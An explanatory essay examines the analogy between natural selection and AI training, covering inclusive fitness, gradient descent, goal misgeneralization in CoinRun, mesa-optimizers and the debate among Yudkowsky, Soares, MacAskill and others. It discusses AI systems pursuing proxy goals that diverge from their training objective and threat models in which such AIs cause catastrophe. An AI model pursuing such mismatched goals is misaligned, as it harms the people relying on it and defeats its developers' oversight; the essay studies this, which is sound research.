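# The evolution analogy for AI training: what human evolution shows about learned values

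## Natural selection, gradient descent and the terms of the comparison

Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet the humans it produced invented contraception and use it widely. Nate Soares and some other writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, infer from this that an AI trained on one objective will probably end up wanting something else. This inference, called the evolution analogy, compares natural selection, which changes the mix of genes in a population, with a very different process, training, which changes the numbers inside a neural network.

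### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies than their rivals become more common in a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin summarized it in three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives in his 1978 wording. Individuals of a species differ from one another (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, who also have long legs. This doesn't require any wolf to want long legs or descendants. A population can satisfy all three principles and still not evolve if selection holds two variants in balance, but the principles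 are good enough for a comparison with AI.

Geneticists follow the process through relative frequency, the share of a population's gene copies at one position that are of a given variant. Suppose variant A makes up 10% of the copies, and animals mate at random. Then 1% of animals carry two copies of A, 18% carry one and 81% carry none. Suppose also that these groups leave offspring in the ratio 1.2 to 1.1 to 1.0. A's share in the next generation is

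(0.01 × 1.2 + 0.09 × 1.1) / (0.01 × 1.2 + 0.18 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0) = 0.111 / 1.02,

or about 10.9%. If every group left twice as many offspring, the next generation would be twice as large and A's share would still be 10.9%, because only the ratios matter.

That calculation treats fitness as a number of offspring. This is a simplification, because the number also depends on luck. A healthy animal killed by lightning before it breeds was still fit. Philosophers of biology therefore mostly treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry. Even the average number of offspring is not quite the right measure. The entry borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one type has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady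 type multiplies fourfold and the alternating type only threefold. Other cases require further corrections, and nobody has a short formula for fitness that covers them all. An engineer can write down a training objective in a line or two, and this difference is one reason people doubt whether selection has an objective at all.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

An organism's genes can also spread through its relatives. This is why selection has not eliminated sterile worker ants, which leave no offspring and spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae. Hamilton (1964) explained such cases mathematically in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. The coefficient of relatedness, r, is the expected fraction of an organism's genes that a given relative also inherited from their shared ancestors. It is 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first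 cousin.

Hamilton's rule states that a gene for helping spreads when

rB > C,

where B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help and C is the number the helper gives up. Take help that costs the helper 1 offspring and gives a full sibling 3. Since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, the gene spreads. The same help to a half-sibling yields 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the gene declines.

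Counting copies of the gene shows why this works. Suppose the gene is rare and the helper has one copy. Each of the helper's offspring would carry it with probability one-half, so giving up one offspring loses half an expected copy. The sibling carries the gene with probability one-half and, if so, passes it to each offspring with probability one-half, so each extra niece or nephew adds an expected quarter of a copy. Three of them add three-quarters, more than the half lost. Hamilton concluded that an animal in his model world would give up its life only to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

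Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness (r). Hamilton starts with the organism's own offspring, removes the effects of help or harm from others, and adds the organism's effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by r. If the helper above would have had 4 offspring alone, and helping leaves it with 3 but adds 1.5 through the sibling, its inclusive fitness is 4.5. People often add up all the offspring of all the relatives instead, but *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) warns that this counts the same births twice. Nieces and nephews who would have existed anyway add nothing to the helper's inclusive fitness.

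Biologists still argue about how widely the concept applies. The calculation assumes that the effects of different animals add up, which isn't always true. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts this criticism but argues that the assumption is roughly true under the weak, gradual selection that Hamilton thought responsible for complex adaptations. Some experimental evidence supports using Hamilton's rule slightly beyond its official assumptions. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, robots with artificial genomes evolved under conditions that broke several of those assumptions (though not the one about adding costs and benefits), and the rule still correctly predicted when altruism would evolve.

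None of this requires an animal to know about relatedness, let alone calculate it. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* describes the usual claim, which is that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximise fitness. The mechanisms behind this can be crude. Many birds feed whatever young they find in their nest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* entry explains, and this usually works well because the young in most nests are the bird's own. Cuckoos lay their eggs in such nests, and the other birds raise their chicks.

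### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A large language model has billions of them. For a given input, such as a piece of text, the parameters determine the output. Training uses a loss, L, which is a single number that measures how far the output is from the target. "Training objective" is a broader term for any quantity that a training process pushes up or down.

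Gradient descent is training that repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the notation common to textbooks such as Kneusel's *Math for Deep Learning* (2022), give or take a symbol, the update is

θ ← θ − η∇L.

The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The minus sign points the step toward lower loss, and the learning rate η scales the step.

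A network with one parameter, θ, illustrates this. It multiplies its input by θ, and its only training example is an input of 2 with a target of 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4(2θ − 6). At θ = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the first update moves θ to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The slope is now −9.6, so the next update moves θ to 2.28 and the loss drops to about 2.07. Further updates bring θ closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

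Developers of language models apply this procedure in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, a standard choice that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The procedure uses every token in the text to correct the model.

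In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the score for language models usually comes from either a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer or a simple program that checks the answer against a reference. Often the whole answer receives a single reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) includes an especially simple version called STaR, in which the model answers many questions, the algorithm discards every answer with zero reward, and the model trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text. The model still changes through gradient descent on a prediction loss, although discarding failures and copying successes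 resembles selection.

The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters. It need not be among the model's inputs, and the algorithm does not write the goal of maximising it into the network. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that a model trained on reward R will not necessarily have maximising R as its goal, and may not even have learned what R is. He thought evolution was a perfectly fine illustration of this, but that the point could be made without it.

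### Why good results in training do not settle the goal

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level towards a coin. In the version that *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes, the coin sits at the far right of every training level, and the agent learns to reach it consistently. An agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would make the same moves and collect the same reward in these levels, so the reward does not favour either goal. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it completely.

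This change is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or evolved and those in which it now acts. Adding a second parameter to the one-parameter network reproduces the problem. Let the output be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is the quantity the designer cares about and x₂ is another quantity that happens to equal it throughout training. The target is 3x₁, so any pair of parameters that sums to 3 gives zero training loss. The pair (3, 0) uses only x₁, (0, 3) uses only x₂, and gradient descent starting from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), which uses both equally. After a shift to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the correct output is 6, but the three networks give 6, 0 and 3, even though their outputs on the training data were identical.

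The problem can also arise when the two goals overlap imperfectly in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous kind of shift by two proportions: α, the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and β, the larger share of such situations after deployment. Suppose the agent earns 1 for the coin and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.001. An agent that always runs to the right averages 0.999 in training, a shortfall few developers would notice. If β is 0.95, it averages 0.05 in deployment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that raising α by varying the training levels can reduce the problem, but a developer has to think of the variation first.

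A proxy is something that correlated with the training objective during training and that the system pursues instead. For the CoinRun agent, the proxy is the right-hand end of the level. For the bird, it is a chick in the nest, which correlated with relatedness until cuckoos began laying eggs in other birds' nests. The system's learned values are whatever it actually pursues, and inner misalignment is a difference between those values and the training objective. A badly chosen objective is a separate fault. CoinRun's designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the agent still learned to pursue something else.

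Inner misalignment also differs from incompetence. An agent that falls into every pit on an unfamiliar level has lost its abilities, and its failure reveals little about its goal. The CoinRun agent kept its abilities and used them to get to the wrong place. This evidence is behavioural, so *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) rightly describes a policy that *appears* to optimise a different goal. One can use the terms above without deciding whether such an agent wants anything in the way a person does.

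### What corresponds to what

In the evolution analogy, humans correspond to the CoinRun agent. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is a dialogue between two writers who disagree about the analogy. The one who defends it describes its core loosely as a process that selected very hard for X and produced a mind that tries to do Y. Predicting anything about AI from this requires deciding which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training, and that is disputed from the first row of the table below onward. CuriousApe11 objects that selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, which engineers mostly choose in AI, so gradient descent corresponds better to learning within a single brain. Byrnes thinks this is basically correct. The table gives the usual correspondence as the mapping to test, with the main doubt about each row.

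| In evolution | In AI training | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training by gradient descent | Whether selection resembles training, or resembles the engineers' choice of architecture and learning rule |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Training objective (loss or reward) | Whether selection has an objective in the sense that training has one |
| A human being | A trained model | Whether the individual or the whole species is the right unit |
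| Human motives, such as hunger and sexual desire | Learned values | How closely human motives track fitness |
| The environments of human ancestors | Training data and training tasks | Whether developers can vary training enough to expose proxies |
| Contraception in modern societies | Behaviour that departs from the objective after a distribution shift | Whether trained models do the same, and how often |

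## The argument from evolution and its versions

### How the argument developed

The argument began as a point about biology. In November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the AI version, posted *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and do not aim at fitness. Yudkowsky explained this with a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose is in the designer's mind, and the tool won't change shape to fit the wrong screw. Natural selection has no mind to hold a purpose. People inherited a liking for sugar, without the reason for it, from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children.

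*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the vocabulary that many later versions of the argument use. A base optimizer is a process, such as gradient descent, that searches for a system that scores well on some objective. The system it finds may itself be an optimizer that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues called such a system a mesa-optimizer, and called the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem.

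Humans are the usual example of a mesa-optimizer. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how early evolution built in behaviours directly, such as growing towards light. Later animals had drives such as hunger and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. A hungry person can open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, though no gene specifies that behaviour.

*IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the debate, takes two reasons for expecting a gap from the 2019 paper. One is the ambiguity already seen in CoinRun. The other is that training which favours simple solutions tends to find a simple proxy before a complicated objective that fits the data equally well. For instance, avoiding pain and hunger is a simpler goal than maximising inclusive genetic fitness. Neither reason depends on evolution, which serves here as an example.

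In June 2022, Yudkowsky gave evolution a much larger role in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) publication of his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He co-founded MIRI. One item uses human evolution to argue against the assumption that training hard on an exact objective produces a system that pursues that objective everywhere. He writes that this did not happen with humans, "the only case we know about", and that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again.

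Yudkowsky gives one of these reasons in a later item of the MIRI list. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal can go uncorrected because the AI may still behave perfectly on every training case. He thinks this is why human abilities extended as far as Moon landings while human motives stopped tracking fitness. From this he infers the general rule that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

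Soares used the same idea that year in *A central AI alignment problem* to forecast a sharp left turn, a stage at which AI systems begin to work well far outside their training but their alignment does not carry over. His central analogy was that apes ate and mated without reasoning about genes, and their human descendants did not switch to reasoning about genes once they could. *Sharp Left Turn*, a commentary on the post, adds that the forecast is not just an observation about what has generalised so far but rests on a view some people at MIRI hold about the mechanism that would produce such systems.

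The popular version appears in chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where two aliens try to predict what humans will want. *IABIED Book Review* retells the story. One alien expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects humans to have a collection of drives that correlate with fitness, and to go on valuing these for their own sake after they understand what fitness is. The second alien is right, since humans use contraception and eat sucralose, a sweetener without calories.

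Sucralose is a poor example of human desires working against reproductive fitness. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that in a rich society too much sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a sweetener without calories improves their fitness. Eating sucralose doesn't keep people from reproducing. Contraception is a better example, although sucralose still shows that people want the sweetness and not the calories.

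The book argues from cases like these that the link between an AI's training and its eventual preferences will be complicated and hard to predict. It concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

### The premises

A good deal has to happen between a taste for sweet things and that last claim. Put together, the versions above need roughly these premises:

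1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in human ancestors, strongly and for a very long time.
2. The resulting humans have general intelligence and many motives that went along with fitness in ancestral environments, but they do not in general aim to maximise fitness.
3. Humans kept these motives after their environment changed and after they learned what fitness is.
4. Gradient descent resembles selection in the respects that matter. It favours whatever scores well on the training objective, and it does not write that objective into the system as a goal.
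5. An advanced AI will act in conditions very different from those of its training.
6. Developers will fail to find the mismatch in the AI's values, or fail to repair it, before the AI is powerful enough to do great harm.
7. A powerful AI with mismatched values would leave little of what people care about.

The first three are about human history, the fourth is the analogy itself, and the last three are about AI systems and the people who build them. Writers stop at different points on the list, which is one reason they often misunderstand each other.

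| Conclusion | Premises it uses |
|---|---|
| Training on X need not produce a desire for X | 1 and 2 |
| This holds even for a learner that understands X and knows what process made it | 1 to 3 |
| A mismatch is the likely default for AI | 1 to 4 |
| The mismatch will be large and unpredictable enough to be catastrophic | 1 to 7 |

### What a single case can support

Steven Byrnes has carefully stated the two weakest conclusions. His Claim A, made in reply to CuriousApe11, is that a model trained on reward X will not necessarily desire X. Every animal is an example, though for most animals the point is trivial, since a squirrel has no idea what inclusive genetic fitness is. His Claim B is that this remains true even if the model fully understands X and that the training algorithm created it. He thinks humans are the only available example of Claim B.

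A claim that something is "not necessarily" true needs only one exception to support it, and humans are one. The CoinRun agent is another exception for Claim A, and it involves no comparison with biology. The agent doesn't support Claim B, because it understands nothing about its own training.

Humans provide only limited evidence about Claim B, though. They learned about genes in the last century or two, long after selection had shaped their motives, and selection has had only a few generations to act on people who understand it. So the human case shows that understanding an objective late doesn't by itself make anyone adopt it. Training may still be changing an AI when it comes to understand its training objective, and humans are not much of a precedent for that.

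*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional debate between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says human evolution has disproved the "naïve mirroring expectation", the idea that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. Simplicia agrees that this was a really dumb idea, and the debate is largely about what remains open once both reject it. She doesn't think it follows that "we train for X and get X" never works. She says whether it works depends on what X is and how the training is done.

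She gives her own example, in which researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), looked inside it, and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir replies that this was a fact about one task, one test and one optimizer. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to human evolution. A single success or failure can disprove a claim of "never" or "always", but it can't establish how often either outcome occurs.

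A claim about what is likely by default does need a frequency, or else a theory that supplies one. A frequency needs a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one that their record is a guide to it. Suppose the class is every process that trains or selects a general intelligence, and let p be the share of those processes that produce mismatched values. Someone who starts out thinking every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely expects p to be 1/2. After one observed mismatch, Laplace's rule of succession raises the expected value to

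(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

That person would then put 90% probability on p being between about 0.22 and 0.97. Ten independent mismatches in a row would have raised the expected value to 11/12. One case is therefore some evidence that mismatch is the default, but mismatch could still be the exception. The calculation also assumes that AI training belongs in the same class as human evolution. Someone who gives that assumption even odds, and would keep an expected value of 1/2 if it were false, ends up at about 0.58.

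The disagreement is about that assumption. Yudkowsky defines the class by its result. In the MIRI list, he anticipates the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than natural selection. He complains that readers who raise it give weight to cases that produced no general intelligence and discount the one case that did.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope calls human evolution "a very bad reference class" for predicting the abilities of AI, because nobody trains AI by the mechanism that evolution used. Selection adjusts a learning process that starts from scratch in each individual, runs for billions of steps for each step of selection, and disappears when the individual dies. Pope is arguing about the predicted jump in ability, but his objection also applies to values, since people acquire many of their values during their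 lifetimes.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes that there is only one case. He counts each human life as a separate case, in which the brain's reward system trains a person who ends up caring about things other than reward. This has happened billions of times, and he considers the process much closer to AI training than evolution is. On his count mismatch is extremely common, but it is also less frightening, because he regards this process as the only known way to produce human-compatible values.

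None of these classes is clearly the right one, and with only one undisputed case, the conclusion depends mostly on which class is chosen. That leaves Yudkowsky's theoretical argument. If training corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals that look harmless, we have a reason to expect mismatch without counting cases. The strength of that reason depends on how often wrong goals persist through training without ever producing a wrong answer, and human history provides no measurement of that for neural networks.

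### From a mismatch to a catastrophe

Later in 2022, after people had pushed back on his statement that humans don't maximise inclusive genetic fitness, Soares separated three claims he thought they were conflating. The first is that humans do not literally optimise for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He hoped nobody would dispute this, and offered thought experiments for anyone who did. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third is that minds do not converge on niceness, so AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation. He endorsed the third claim but did not argue for it there.

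The second claim is about how bad a mismatch of the human kind would be if it occurred, and leaves open how likely one is. Soares grants that most people care about their children, and that this looks close to caring about fitness. He is pessimistic because he thinks optimisation pushes things to extremes, where pursuing two similar goals would lead to very different worlds. An AI that optimised this strongly would exaggerate any difference between its ends and ours. Humans illustrate the argument, but they are not especially strong optimisers of anything, so their case can't show how far the exaggeration would go.

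The confidence in the 2025 book also comes largely from an argument other than the evolution analogy. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that human values are a tiny target in the space of possible goals and that current training is bad at hitting it. The review compares their position to holding a lottery ticket, since nobody knows which number will win but anyone can be confident that a particular ticket will lose. The comparison works if the goals that training might produce are spread out like lottery numbers, but not if training on human text and human feedback concentrates them near human values. Human evolution can't settle which is true, because it is a single case and involved neither human text nor human feedback.

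The word "unpredictable" fits awkwardly with the story of the two aliens, one of whom predicts the outcome correctly. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia thinks that observers of early humans could have worked out that their civilised descendants would care about "sex and sugar and fun". Doomimir concedes that sane observers could have, but says they could also name the strange things today's language models will come to care about, whereas people can't. That may be right, but then the difficulty lies in present human understanding of neural networks, which could improve, rather than in the nature of outer optimisation.

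### MacAskill and his critics

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known objection to this use of evolution in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X. He thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for showing that a system outside its training conditions doesn't automatically do what its makers trained it for. But he thinks it is a bad analogy for judging how difficult alignment is.

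MacAskill argues that the most basic difference is that evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce beings that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. Developers also have tools that selection lacks. They can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can shape an individual mind in detail during training, whereas selection could only pick among randomly varying genomes. They can also look inside the network, at least partly, and train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which selection strongly rewarded.

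Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misstated the chapter. On Gillen's reading, the evolution analogy and some AI examples support only a modest claim. There is a complicated relationship between a training environment and the preferences that come out of it, even within a single training run, and nobody understands that relationship well. Further premises then do the rest of the work:

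- Some of these complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch.
- Some appear in behaviour only after the AI has done a lot of thinking and learning.
- Others appear only once the AI has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or has built new AIs.

The book says that if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, its message would be that if any *fool* builds it, everyone dies. Gillen complained that MacAskill had removed this supporting argument and then presented the analogy as though it supported the strong conclusion by itself.

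Gillen's reading makes the chapter more reasonable, but it also concedes most of MacAskill's point. If the analogy supports only the modest claim, it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is, and the case that alignment is difficult has to rest on the premises about spotting and patching. By Gillen's own account, the chapter supports the spotting premise briefly, with examples, and does not support the patching premise at all. He argued that the weird behaviour of current language models, which the book describes at length, shows that current techniques for spotting and patching are not working well.

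Another commenter thought Gillen was holding MacAskill to a standard of precision that the book doesn't meet. Gillen had distinguished a single training run from the wider process in which people inspect the results and adjust. The commenter doubted that many readers would make this distinction, and asked how an argument about the single run applies to the wider process. Gillen answered that the argument applies easily if strange goals are hard to diagnose from behaviour and the fixes don't generalise. That is true, but the dispute is about whether those conditions hold.

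Another reply to MacAskill challenged his point about testing, arguing that nobody can convincingly stage the change that matters, from an AI with few options to one with enormous power. Superiors who give a disloyal general one battalion at a time learn little about what he would do with the whole army. This is a serious objection to relying on behavioural tests alone, but it doesn't apply to tools for looking inside the network, and it doesn't depend on comparing AI with evolution.

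Even some of the book's allies don't put much weight on the analogy. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agreed with MacAskill that it is informative in some ways "but of limited value". Harms works at MIRI and is far more pessimistic than MacAskill, but he attributed much of the difference to how incompetent he expects people to be. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's account of what evolution suggests about AI goals excellent, but notes several disanalogies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss.

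### Evolution as an illustration

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered differently. He said the book discusses the differences between evolution and machine learning, and that its main case does not depend on the analogy. In his account, evolution illustrates that the link between the training objective and the final goals of a mind that has become much smarter is complex and contingent by default. The argument was never "evolution didn't align us, therefore humans won't align AI". He thinks the point can be seen from first principles, and that evolution features so prominently because it happened to be how researchers first noticed the point.

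*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, makes a similar argument. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI might pass through a stage of shallow drives, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, and inherit a mess of misdirected goals from it. But they call this just one possible example of how things could get complicated, and they expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

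Bensinger restated the argument without evolution. He argued that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that balance out to good performance in training. Current AI systems show many signs of such forces, including strange drives that appear even when companies try hard to make their models normal. The companies' fixes also seem to hide problems without fixing their causes, so a safeguard that took great effort to build in English may fail when the user switches to Portuguese.

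MacAskill was not persuaded that any of this makes catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. He has put the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what is counted. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all the alignment work people might do, some of it with AI's help, would not be enough.

If evolution is only an illustration, most differences between natural selection and gradient descent don't weaken the argument. A difference matters only if the general argument relied on the two being alike in that respect. But an illustration makes a claim easier to understand without making it more probable. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky seems to use human evolution both to illustrate a general argument that applies to natural selection and gradient descent alike, and as a warning that is dangerous to ignore. It can be both, as long as people count the warning as only one case.

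One critic on LessWrong complained that natural selection had never helped him predict how any form of gradient descent behaves. The analogy doesn't distinguish Adam from AdamW, two common variants, so he saw no reason to trust predictions of doom based on it. Bensinger could reasonably answer that he isn't using the analogy to predict anything. The prediction then has to come from the general argument about training, and two of the three steps in his version of that argument are observations about language models that people can check.

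## What natural selection can be said to optimise

People often shorten the argument's first premise, about selection for inclusive genetic fitness, to "evolution optimised humans for fitness". This makes selection sound like an engineer working to a specification. Biologists can state exactly what selection does, and it does less than this wording implies.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for evolutionary change in 1970, having set out to rederive Hamilton's results on help between relatives. It applies to any measurable characteristic z, such as leg length or the share of an animal's gene copies that are of variant A:

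Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The left side is the change in the population's average z over one generation. On the right, w is the number of offspring a parent leaves and w̄ is the average of w.

The first term is the contribution of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if parents with a high z tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.

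The second term covers differences between parents and offspring. Δz is the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own z, and E is an average over all parents. Multiplying by w makes large families count for more. For a gene in a sexual species, the comparison is between the parent's own gene copies and the ones it passes on. Birch lists mutation and environmental change among the processes this term covers, along with genes that get into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs. If selection alone would lengthen the average wolf's legs by 1 cm, but winter food shortages leave every pup's legs 1 cm shorter than its parents', the two terms cancel and the average doesn't change.

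The earlier example, in which variant A made up 10% of gene copies, illustrates the first term. Let z be 1, 1/2 or 0 for animals with two, one or no copies of A, and let w be 1.2, 1.1 or 1.0. The covariance is 0.009 and w̄ is 1.02, so the first term is about 0.0088. If inheritance is fair, the second term is zero and A's share rises from 10% to about 10.9%, the same result we got by counting copies directly.

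Dividing by w̄ cancels out population growth, which is why doubling everyone's offspring in the earlier example made no difference to A's share. Selection changes relative frequencies within a population in the same way whether the population is growing or dying out.

*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a LessWrong post, draws a similar distinction between maximising the number of one's descendants and maximising one's share of the species' descendants. It suggests that the share is the target specifically in sexual species. The Price equation applies without that restriction, since it compares parents with the rest of any chosen population, sexual or not.

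Selection need not raise average fitness. If z is fitness itself, the first term of the equation is the variance of w divided by w̄, which can't be negative, but the second term can cancel it. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) explains why. Suppose that in a population of constant size, half the animals leave 1.2 surviving offspring and the other half leave 0.8. If offspring inherited these numbers, the next generation would average 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. But the average in a population of constant size is always 1. The offspring of successful parents face stiffer competition than their parents did, because more of their rivals also had successful parents. The second term is therefore −0.04, which cancels the gain. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" describes only the first term, though people often take it to say that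 fitness always increases.

### A gene that spreads while its population shrinks

Selection can also lower average reproductive output. Suppose a gene gives its carriers an advantage over non-carriers but harms everyone, perhaps by making carriers grab food in a way that ruins the feeding ground. Carriers leave 1.05 times as many offspring as non-carriers, and everyone's output is multiplied by 1.1 − 0.3p, where p is the gene's frequency. For simplicity, each animal has one parent and inherits that parent's type.

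The population's growth factor is the average output,

w̄ = (1 + 0.05p)(1.1 − 0.3p),

and the Price equation gives the change in the gene's frequency as

Δp = 0.05p(1 − p)(1.1 − 0.3p)/w̄ = 0.05p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.05p).

The factor 1.1 − 0.3p, which contains all of the shared harm, cancels out. The remaining expression is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the gene always spreads.

| Gene's frequency now | Population change over one generation | Gene's frequency in the next generation |
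|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.8% | 1.05% |
| 10% | +7.5% | 10.4% |
| 40% | about 0 | 41.2% |
| 70% | −7.9% | 71.0% |
| 100% | −16% | 100% |

A gene that starts at a frequency of 1% takes about 86 generations to reach 40%. The population grows until then and shrinks afterwards, halving about every four generations once every animal carries the gene. No animal can avoid this decline by losing the gene, because in a large population one animal's loss would barely change the gene's frequency, and that animal would have about 5% fewer offspring.

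Carriers leave 1.05 × (1.1 − 0.3p) offspring each, which is less than 1 once p passes about 0.49. From then on, even the number of copies of the gene falls every generation, although its share of the population keeps growing. So this process maximises neither the number of animals nor the number of copies of the gene.

Lehmann and Rousset derive the general condition from Hamilton's model. A gene spreads if rB − C is positive, but each carrier changes the population's average output by B − C, measured against a baseline of 1. A selfish gene has a negative C, because its carrier gains, and a negative B, because others lose. With C = −0.05, B = −0.3 and r = 0, rB − C is +0.05 and B − C is −0.25, so the gene spreads and average output falls. Biologists have modelled how this kind of selection could drive a population to extinction.

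Competition between populations may work against such genes, but it doesn't remove their advantage within a population. For the evolution analogy, this means we can't tell from the number of humans alone how well humans serve the quantity that selection acts on.

### Whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness

Hamilton thought selection would lead each organism to behave as if it were maximising its own inclusive fitness, which counts only the effects that organism causes. The harmful gene doesn't refute this proposal, because the proposal makes no claim about average fitness. Its main defenders are the biologists Alan Grafen, Stuart West and Andy Gardner.

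*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, which West co-wrote, gives two conditions that a quantity must meet for organisms to look designed to maximise it. The organism must control the quantity, and selection must favour genes that increase it. An animal's number of offspring fails the first condition if it depends on help from neighbours, since the animal can't control its neighbours' genes. Inclusive fitness leaves out the help or harm that an animal receives because its neighbours differ from the average. It meets both conditions when the effects of different animals simply add together.

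Levin and Grafen point out that a biologist can use this to predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved.

Much of the dispute is about what happens when effects don't add up. Lehmann and Rousset give a model in which each animal sacrifices itself for a neighbour, before breeding, with probability z. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to

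(1 − z)(1 + az′),

where z′ is the neighbour's probability of sacrifice and a is the size of the benefit. The effects aren't additive, because help is worthless to an animal that has already sacrificed itself. Selection stops changing z at

z* = (ar − 1)/(a(1 + r)).

For r = 1/2 and a = 4, this is 1/6, and the animals average 1.39 times the baseline number of offspring. If they all had z = 3/8, they would average 1.56, but variants that sacrificed themselves less often would then spread.

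One can still write down a function that peaks at 1/6, namely r log(1 + az) + log(1 − z). Lehmann and Rousset accept that the animals behave as if they were maximising it, but they don't find this illuminating, because neither logarithm corresponds to a recognisable rate of survival or reproduction. They object that Grafen's proofs assume additive effects and so leave out social interactions of this sort.

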